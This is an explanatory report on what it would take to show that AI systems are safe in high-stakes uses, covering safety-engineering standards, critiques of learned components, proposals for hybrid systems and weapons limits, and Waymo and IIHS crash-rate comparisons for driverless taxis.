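# Whether artificial intelligence has been shown to be safe in high-stakes use, and what proof would take

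## What it takes to show that an AI system is safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write, translate, program and answer questions, and they do much of this well. Researchers disagree about whether these systems can also do work in which a mistake could kill or injure someone, or do other serious damage that is hard to undo. The question is practical because AI is already used in healthcare and critical infrastructure, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts.

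Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce text, including computer code. These models are general-purpose, so the same one may draft a letter and answer a question about chest pain. Many groups have measured their performance on language tasks and found it strong. The dispute is over how much of that performance carries over to uses in which errors hurt people.

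### What AI systems do well in late 2026

The good record now extends beyond simple work such as summaries and exam questions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the aid of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof.

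People trust the result anyway because it came in a form that a computer can check. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a mathematical argument step by step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. Lean's checker can check a language model's work because it is a much older and more literal kind of software, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In October, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had also published a broad set of results on open problems, with Lean code, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

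AI systems are also completing longer programming jobs. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps) complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's figures about its own products, and they vary a good deal with the type of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

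METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the same trend with a measure it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's original 2025 chart showed this length doubling about every seven months, and for more recent models the doubling time has been closer to four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. METR's new tasks included some that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered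 useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The unevenness comes from how developers improve models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can score each attempt immediately, as in mathematics and code, and badly where success is vague or slow to confirm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that test designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score, so their charts overstate what AI can do in messy real work. He relies largely on companies' internal data. OpenAI's figures show success at least doubling in seven months, so his objection is more about the size of the gains than whether they exist.

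Besides involving language, most of the tasks AI does best therefore let a person or program check the output, and leave time to correct an error before it does harm. Even a faulty check usually does no serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code meant to verify it. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians lost some time, but nobody was hurt and they could check the work again.

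### What the terms mean

Over decades of work on aircraft, railways and reactors, safety engineers have developed a vocabulary for systems whose errors can cause harm before anyone can correct them. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian steps back in time. A *safety-critical system* is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. A *high-stakes use* is any use in which an error can cause death, injury or other serious harm that is hard to undo. The last two terms overlap, but a system can be in high-stakes use even if no engineer designed it as a safety-critical system, as when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday to see a doctor.

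The *operational domain* is the set of conditions (places, users, kinds of input) in which a system is meant to work and to which the evidence about it applies. The *failure rate* is the number of harmful failures per unit of use. The unit has to be stated, since one failure per million answers is not directly comparable to one per million miles. The *human baseline* is the rate of harm when people do the same task under comparable conditions.

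The word "safety" causes confusion because people use it to mean different things. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of AI in vehicles, medical robots and power grids, limits the word to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It does not focus on chatbots, though it acknowledges that their failures can also hurt people. AI developers also use the word to cover misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A developer and a safety engineer can therefore both say that they have tested a model for safety when they have tested entirely different things. For example, a hospital cannot use evidence that a model refuses to help build a weapon to judge whether it gets doses right.

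The engineering usage is helpful in one respect, which is that it treats safety as a matter of degree. For the National Academies committee, risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate in that context. A claim that a system is safe is therefore largely incomplete unless it names the use and the tolerated level of risk.

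### Capability claims and safety claims

A *capability claim* is a claim that a system can do a task, and showing the system doing the task supports it. Sometimes one success is enough. Alpöge needed one valid proof, and earlier failed attempts would not make it less valid. OpenAI's agents are useful at a 46% success rate because a researcher can discard the failed attempts.

A *safety claim* says that harm from a system in a given use stays below a specified level. It has to hold under all conditions of use, including those that nobody tested. Successes are only indirect evidence for it. A thousand correct answers show that failures are not very common under the test conditions. We can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from that result, but showing that the rate is very low requires a very large number of trials.

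A proof can establish a claim about all cases without testing each one. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have a formally proven guarantee of this kind. If set theory is sound, no invalid argument can get past either of them. Nobody has anything comparable for large language models. A model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples, and even a perfect fit to those examples guarantees nothing about new ones. The National Academies committee notes that statistical guarantees exist, but that they depend on assumptions that fail in practice. The case for a model's safety therefore has to rest on testing, experience in use, and safeguards around the model.

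Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly, and a hospital gives it two jobs. In the first, it drafts 1,000 letters a day, and clerks read every letter before it is sent. About 50 drafts contain a mistake. If the clerks catch nine mistakes in ten, five faulty letters go out, and a phone call corrects most of them. The system saves the clerks a lot of typing, and the hospital is probably pleased with it.

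In the other job, the system sets 1,000 drug doses a day, and nobody checks them. About 50 are wrong. A wrong dose is a hazard but does not always do harm, so suppose that one in ten injures the patient. The system then injures five patients a day, with the same score as before. Raising the score to 99.9%, which would be a remarkable advance on most tests, would still leave one wrong dose a day and one injured patient every ten days.

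If the hospital keeps the 95% system but adds a pharmacist who catches 99 of every 100 wrong doses, it injures a patient about once every 20 days, half as often as with the far better model and no pharmacist. A safety claim therefore applies to a system in a particular use, with its safeguards, and a score for the model alone cannot prove or disprove it. The pharmacist's catch rate needs evidence too. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and a pharmacist may well check less carefully after a long run of correct doses. In their view, agents make matters worse because they act on their own, which leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Letting an agent send the hospital's letters itself therefore makes the first job somewhat more like the second.

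Another problem is that the 95% is an average over the questions in the test. Suppose one patient in 50 has failing kidneys, which changes the right dose of many drugs, and the test included no such patients. Even with a perfect test score, the failure rate on the ward could then be anywhere from zero to 2%, or up to 20 wrong doses a day, all given to patients with failing kidneys. Engineers can try to list the conditions that a machine with one narrow function will meet, but the operational domain of a general-purpose model is much harder to define because people may ask it about almost anything.

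Engineers often present a safety claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The taxonomy in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "capability-based" for claims that a system is safe because its design restricts what it can do. These are safety claims, and close to the opposite of what this report calls capability claims.

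### How safe is safe enough

A claim that a system is safe must specify how much risk is acceptable, and there is no single agreed way to set that level. The National Academies committee thinks that setting it takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and that the acceptable level depends on the context. For example, society accepts more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. There are at least three standards of proof, and the same system can meet one but fail another.

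One standard is an absolute failure rate, fixed in advance. For some critical subsystems, engineers demand fewer than one failure in a billion. The National Academies committee contrasts this with the 97.0% accuracy of the best image-recognition program it cites. Mature technologies can achieve very low rates. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. With an absolute rate, everyone knows what the system has to meet, but the requirement can keep out a system that would have hurt fewer people than the present arrangement does.

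Another standard is that the system must cause no more harm than people doing the same task. This takes account of the harm that people already do, which an absolute rate ignores. But it requires measuring that harm under conditions like those the system will face, and choosing which people to compare the system with, such as average drivers or sober and attentive ones. Even if the total harm is the same, different people may be hurt.

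The third possibility is to require operators to reduce risk as far as is practicable. British law has long required employers to protect people at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in effect means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Under this standard, operators must keep making practicable improvements even after a system outperforms humans. But the standard sets no numerical threshold, and honest assessors may disagree about what is practicable.

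The unchecked dosing system in the earlier example injures five patients a day. If the hospital's staff used to injure eight a day when setting the same 1,000 doses, the system passes the human-baseline test. It still fails any absolute limit of the kind that aviation uses, and it fails the test of practicability because the hospital could have added a pharmacist and didn't. People who agree on all these numbers can therefore still disagree about whether the system is safe enough to use.

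There are three main positions on whether real AI systems have been shown to be safe. Some researchers and safety engineers say nobody has yet shown that AI is safe enough for high-stakes use, and the National Academies committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Others reply that there is good evidence of safety where someone has counted the harm over enough use and compared it with the harm humans cause doing the same task, and driverless taxis are the leading example. AI developers, who mostly address misuse and loss of control, say the risk from their models is low as long as the safeguards they describe are in place.

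## The view that safety has not been shown

The National Academies committee makes the most detailed case that current AI falls short of what high-stakes use requires. It begins by noting that developers build machine-learning systems very differently from how engineers build brakes or reactors. Critics of AI in defence have since used the same argument to call for new kinds of AI and for a ban on some uses.

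### Why learned components fall short

Engineers designing a brake controller ordinarily write down what it has to do, then test the product against that document. The National Academies committee points out that a learned component's only specification is its set of training examples. To make a program that recognises pedestrians, developers collect labelled pictures, and training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. No collection of pictures covers every pedestrian in every light, so engineers have to assume that the program will behave sensibly in the cases the pictures leave out.

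The committee describes a program for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program can do well on a test made up of similar pictures and then fail to recognize a bear in a summer meadow.

Training also tends to favour common cases over rare ones, because it usually minimises the average error over all the examples. If one picture in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a program that misses every one of these people loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct the problem. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes a committee member, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

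Rare cases can also become common when a system moves to a new place. A program trained on scans from a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans. According to the National Academies committee, programs trained on images from one kind of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another. The committee also describes a race in which a drone controlled by a learned program beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the program.

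For these reasons the committee doubts that existing learning methods alone can close the gap between 97.0% accuracy and one error in a billion.

### Four properties the committee asks for

The committee wants researchers to give learned components four properties that would make their errors easier to predict, explain and contain.

In uncertainty quantification, a component reports how uncertain it is about each input, accurately enough for the rest of the system to rely on it. One technique for this is conformal prediction, in which the program gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%, instead of a single label. Engineers first run the program on labelled pictures it was not trained on, and work out how large the sets must be for 99% of them to include the right label. The National Academies committee illustrates this with three increasingly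 difficult photographs of a fox squirrel, and the right label is in the set each time. A car that gets a long list of possible labels for something on the road can slow down and take more pictures. However, the 99% is an average, and it holds only if the pictures the program is given in use resemble the ones engineers used to set it.

Traceability is the ability to trace an error to its cause, either the training data or use of the system outside its operational domain. With the bear program, engineers would find the snowy pictures and add pictures of bears without snow. Tools for this exist but take a lot of labour to use. The National Academies committee thinks the size of large language models and their training data has so far made tracing virtually impossible.

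The committee also asks for competence modelling, the ability to detect that an input lies outside what the component has learned. If an X-ray shows a new disease, a diagnostic program should pass the image to a doctor instead of picking the most similar disease in its training data.

The last property, robustness, means staying accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as fog or deliberate tampering. In 2018 researchers made a vision program classify stop signs as speed limit signs by putting stickers on them. The committee reports that accuracy on an established test of resistance to tampering has not risen much above 70%.

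A component with all of these properties would still make mistakes, but the rest of the system would have a better chance of responding to them in time. All four properties were still research problems when the committee finished gathering evidence at the end of 2024.

### Performance guarantees and hybrid systems

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Vincent Carchidi (2026) builds on the committee's work and is more pessimistic about learned components. Carchidi is a defence industry analyst who wrote the paper for the New Lines Institute, a think tank in Washington. He argues that today's most capable models lack "performance guarantees", meaning they are not accurate and consistent enough to work in real conditions without regular human oversight. He notes that people would not accept air travel if one flight in five crashed. Citing experiments on planning and on the stability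 of test scores, he concludes that models have become much more capable without becoming dependable.

Carchidi defines consistency as giving the same output whenever the input is the same. Developers can make a language model largely consistent in this sense by switching off the random element in its choice of words, but the model could still recommend the same wrong dose every time. For safety, it matters much more whether the system stays accurate when conditions change.

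Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, raised this problem in 2018. In a passage that Carchidi quotes, he wrote that it is fairly easy to make a system work in a limited set of circumstances, but hard to guarantee that it will work on data unlike its training data. Developers have since trained models on so much text and so many images that far fewer inputs are new to them. This makes Marcus's objection less serious in everyday use, but it also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to identify, because nobody can say where the training data's coverage ends. The National Academies committee similarly notes that the broad scope of such models makes it harder to characterise the conditions in which they work.

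Carchidi proposes combining machine learning with symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write down facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them. A symbolic program can guarantee correct answers within its rules, and a person can check how it reached them, but its performance collapses outside those rules. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system would use a learned part to handle messy input and a symbolic part to reason about it. Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate about $1.5 billion of investment in such systems over five years. He admits that the approach is a long shot, but defends the investment as a hedge in case machine learning alone never becomes reliable enough.

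### Generative AI and weapons

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks developers released generative AI, which produces text, images or code, before it was ready. The US Department of Defense rates new technologies on a scale of nine Technology Readiness Levels. At levels 1 to 3, researchers work out the basic concept and show that it is possible. At levels 4 to 6, they test the technology in the laboratory, then in more realistic conditions. At levels 7 to 9, they demonstrate a prototype in its working environment, validate it and put it to use.

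According to Carchidi, Cummings argues that generative AI's developers cut short the middle levels. Drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, but generative AI had none before its rapid commercial release. In her view, developers missed the chance to learn its limits from early failures.

Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether onboard or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are false outputs that often sound plausible. This condition is demanding, but it doesn't require hallucinations to stop. If engineers could predict them reliably, a system could hand over to a person or switch to a simpler method when one was likely. The condition is therefore close to the committee's request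 for uncertainty quantification.

The argument from readiness levels shows that evidence is missing, not that the technology is dangerous. Developers can gather some of that evidence after release. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by September 2025, far more than any military trial could have included. But most of that use was low-stakes, and users have no routine way to record which answers led to an injury. Such use is also weak evidence of how a model would perform in a war, when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

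Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks the debate about military risk has focused on the wrong uses. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers worry mainly about AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for surveillance and finding targets, where mistakes can kill civilians. If Khlaaf is right, a developer can have good evidence that its model refuses to help with nerve agents but no evidence of how often it would mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters.

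Others propose less restrictive rules than a ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, wants the law to keep a human in the loop for lethal decisions. That safeguard depends on the person having enough time and independent information to disagree with the machine. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes an AI developer who argues that a company can keep its models out of autonomous weapons by offering access only through the cloud, because such weapons need a model running on the weapon itself. Cummings's ban would go further than cloud-only access, which could still let a model in a distant data centre choose the target.

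### What the 97% figure measures

The contrast between 97.0% and one in a billion is the best-known part of the committee's case, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The 97.0% is a proportion of pictures, while the committee gives no unit for the one in a billion. Aviation engineers usually state that target per flight hour, meaning that a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion hours. We would need to know how many pictures a system processes in an hour, and how often a mistake leads to a catastrophe, to convert one figure into the other.

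Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. With an error rate of 3%, the program would mislabel 1,080 of them. It would meet the aviation target only if no more than about one in a trillion mislabelled pictures led to a catastrophe. By this calculation, the gap is wider than the committee's comparison suggests.

But the system also gets many chances to recognise the same object. A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 30 pictures. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 30 wrong would be far below one in a billion. In practice they are not independent, because the darkness or unusual shape that causes an error in one picture is still there in the next. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified her repeatedly, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle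 and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper on EfficientNet, a fairly old program. The score is also generous, because an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. The program scored about 84% when only its first guess counted. On the other hand, all errors count equally in the test, so mistaking one breed of dog for another lowers the score as much as failing to recognise a person.

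The comparison therefore shows that the two fields have very different expectations, but it does not measure how dangerous any system is. The committee's argument about rare cases is stronger because it would still apply to a program that scored 99.9%.

### Building safe systems from unreliable parts

The committee's finding is about components, and a system can be much safer than its parts. The committee acknowledges this and wants engineers to design systems that meet the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot. The paper *The Safety of Autonomy* similarly argues that existing safety processes still apply, but that engineers need to supplement them where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

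Carchidi is less hopeful, arguing that an error-prone component threatens the whole system because other components rely on its output. He adds that if engineers isolate it so thoroughly that its errors don't matter, they lose most of the benefit of using it. Whether he is right depends on how well the other components can catch its errors.

A second sensor can catch many of the obstacles that the first one misses. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system (which measures distance with laser light) each miss 3% of obstacles, and the car brakes if either detects something. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle only nine times in 10,000. A third sensor with the same miss rate would reduce this to 27 in a million, and six sensors would bring it below one in a billion. But each sensor also adds false alarms, and braking suddenly for nothing can cause a crash.

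Engineers can also add a monitor that detects signs that a component is likely to be wrong and switches the system to more cautious behavior. For example, a car might slow down when the camera system's uncertainty estimate is high, or switch to a simple program that only steers to the side of the road and stops. The monitor only has to detect likely errors, which is easier than producing the right answer, as the component must.

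The calculation for six sensors works only if their failures are unrelated. A single event can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Heavy fog, for instance, can blind both a camera and a lidar. Suppose one in 100 of the camera's misses happens in conditions that defeat all the other sensors too. All six sensors then miss the same obstacle together at least three times in 10,000. That is 300,000 times the one-in-a-billion target, and adding more sensors of the same kinds will not help. Engineers therefore try to combine sensors that work on different physical principles, such as radar and cameras. They also have to show how often the sensors fail together, which is harder than measuring how often each fails alone.

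Learned monitors have a similar weakness. A novelty detector, which is meant to flag unfamiliar objects, compares a new object with what the system has learned to represent. Deep-learning systems tend to represent only the features their training task required. If a new object differs in some other way, the detector may treat it as familiar, and the component it monitors is likely to misjudge the object for the same reason. The National Academies committee adds that engineers cannot fully check a novelty detector before use, because they would have to know that their test examples resemble the unfamiliar objects that will appear in use.

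Human backup can fail in this way too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street because the traffic signals were out. Carchidi writes that the number of sudden requests appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff who help the cars. Stopping is usually a safer way to fail than driving on, but a support team that can easily help one car may be no use when the whole fleet needs help at once.

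### Applying the argument to language models

It is less clear how to build this kind of redundancy around a language model. The committee did not focus on chatbots. It judged that language models were not ready for safety-critical applications, but developers have since replaced the models it was judging several times. Estimating how often a model from late 2026 makes mistakes requires newer evidence.

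The committee's reasons hold up better today than its examples. Developers still specify models through training data, and the committee saw no feasible way to scale existing verification methods to models of this size. Better models make fewer errors, but a hospital can't tell from that alone which errors remain or when they will happen.

A chatbot that answers a question about chest pain has only what the person typed, with nothing like a lidar to check it against. If the person leaves out that the pain spreads down one arm, a second model reading the same message will not have that information either. Two models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes about medicine. A nurse who phones the patient, or a reading from a blood pressure monitor, would be a much better second sensor because it adds new information.

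### Whether symbolic methods keep their guarantees

Carchidi's hybrid systems also depend on the quality of the information they receive. A symbolic program can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its premises, but those conclusions may still be wrong if a premise is false.

This is a small problem in mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was in effect a hybrid in which a language model helped produce proofs and Lean's symbolic checker verified them. The checker dealt only with symbols and did not have to interpret camera images. Even in mathematics, translating between ordinary writing and code can introduce errors, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code showed.

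Suppose a symbolic planner proves that a car's path stays at least two metres from every object on a list, and a learned vision program supplies the list. If the vision program leaves out a pedestrian, the proof is still valid, but the car may hit her. The proof therefore can't make the car safe from errors in perception.

The National Academies committee, whose report Carchidi relies on for much of his case, is cautious about hybrids. It expects them to improve reasoning and make systems easier to explain, but says they do best in simulated environments, have trouble with new tasks and have a limited ability to understand complex surroundings. Carchidi's history of the field includes a similar warning from 1984, when critics of a US military computing programme that relied heavily on symbolic AI objected that its designers could not anticipate every situation and that the systems would act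 inappropriately in the ones they had missed.

Symbolic rules are more useful where the important facts are already recorded as reliable data. A hospital that uses AI to set drug doses could add a rule that blocks any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Both measurements are in the patient's record, so no program has to recognise anything in a picture. If the record and the limits are correct, the hospital can guarantee that no dose above the maximum gets through, even for patients with failing kidneys who were missing from the model's test. The rule would not catch a dose that is too low, or the wrong drug at a permitted dose. For those errors, the hospital would still need a pharmacist or good evidence about the model itself.

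## The view that safety has been shown where harm was counted, as with driverless taxis

Some researchers think one learned system, the driverless taxi, has already been shown to be safe by carrying passengers for hundreds of millions of miles. They judge safety by outcomes. Once a system has done a dangerous job for long enough, people can count the injuries, divide by the amount of use, and compare that rate with the rate for humans doing the same job. The National Academies committee may be right about every weakness of learned components, but if those weaknesses made driverless taxis more dangerous than human drivers, the injuries would show up in the count.

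This approach does not require anyone to explain how the taxi's software reaches its decisions. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Unlike an accuracy score, which covers a single component, a count of injuries also covers the sensors, maps, software, backup systems and remote staff working together in real traffic.

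Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

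The raw number of crashes can make driverless taxis look unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. But the company had put many more cars on the road, and its overall crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. That fall probably exaggerates the improvement, because in June 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stopped requiring reports of many minor bumps. Waymo therefore bases its comparison on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which companies have had to report throughout.

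### How Waymo builds the human baseline

The human baseline starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis run. Waymo keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, one crash involves two human-driven vehicles, whereas a Waymo taxi's crash usually involves only one Waymo. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing crashes by total mileage would therefore understate how often human drivers are involved in crashes by more than 40%.

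The next adjustment is for location. If people in a city had eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and did a fifth of their driving downtown, they would average 3.2. But if the taxis did 70% of their driving downtown, a fairer baseline would be 6.2, the average for people who split their driving the same way. Waymo makes this calculation using small areas of each city.

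The last step is to adjust for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so police records contain about 68 of every 100. Waymo therefore multiplies the human rate for crashes with any injury by about 1.5. It doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Most of the reduction in injury crashes remains without this correction. Waymo's taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a corrected human rate of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and that comparison uses no correction.

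San Francisco has a larger influence on the result, accounting for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. This is because the human baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, although Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities. Anyone who distrusts that baseline can leave the city out. In the other four areas, Waymo's published rates imply about 127 injury crashes, compared with about 470 for human drivers over the same distance, still a reduction of 73%.

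Waymo cannot adjust the human baseline for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do more night driving than people do, the baseline understates how often people would crash driving the same hours. But the baseline also includes old cars with few safety features. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive against new cars only. Waymo cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, which made roughly that comparison over 25 million miles. Waymo's taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

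### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95% figure is based on very few serious crashes. Waymo's taxis had 55 fewer than the company expected from human drivers, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The taxis had one serious crash per 90 million miles, compared with an expected one per 4.7 million for human drivers.

With only three crashes, luck could have noticeably affected the result. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence interval from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer serious crashes if the taxis' true average over this distance were 8.8, and a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.6. The interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of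 between 85% and 99%.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the data. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report describes an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. The improvement would fall to 90% if three more serious cases doubled the count, or if the expected number were half of what Waymo calculates. An error would have to be far larger than either of these to make the taxis as dangerous as human drivers.

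The count includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which someone else ran into the taxi. It also includes deaths, though Waymo's taxis have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026 as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. The IIHS researchers instead left the human total unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

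The researchers started with 1,692 records that driverless-car companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described the same incident, so the records covered 977 separate incidents. The researchers were left with 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two whose descriptions were unusable.

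The researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left generally did not. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver. They treated every "maybe" as a yes to avoid making the taxis look safer than they were.

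Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by then, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans |
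|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo's taxis had two. By June 2026 the taxis had driven 21 million miles in the city, and their rate of injury crashes was 84% below that of human drivers, according to Waymo's own data.

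Some of the results for particular kinds of crash are similarly weak. Waymo's taxis had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. The finding on rear-end crashes is clearer, with Waymo's taxis running into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

The researchers were much less positive about the federal data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Companies often send several reports of one crash, and they had redacted part of nearly every description. Reading hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow and will become impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location and to record injuries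 on the scale that police already use. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that the taxis are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Why 68% is not 82%

The headline figures differ mainly because they cover different crashes. The 68% figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, the IIHS researchers found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

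Both methods put Waymo's injury crash rate at just under a fifth of the human rate. IIHS counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and about 1.5 for humans. Waymo's figures are 0.67 and 3.77, both about two and a half times as high. Waymo counts minor injuries that people would not have reported to the police and raises the human figure to account for them, while IIHS leaves them out of both rates. The agreement is good evidence that neither way of handling unreported crashes produced the result.

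The 81% is less certain than it looks because it rests on only 14 crashes. For another seven, the reports did not record whether anyone was hurt or how badly. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's rate would still be more than 70% lower.

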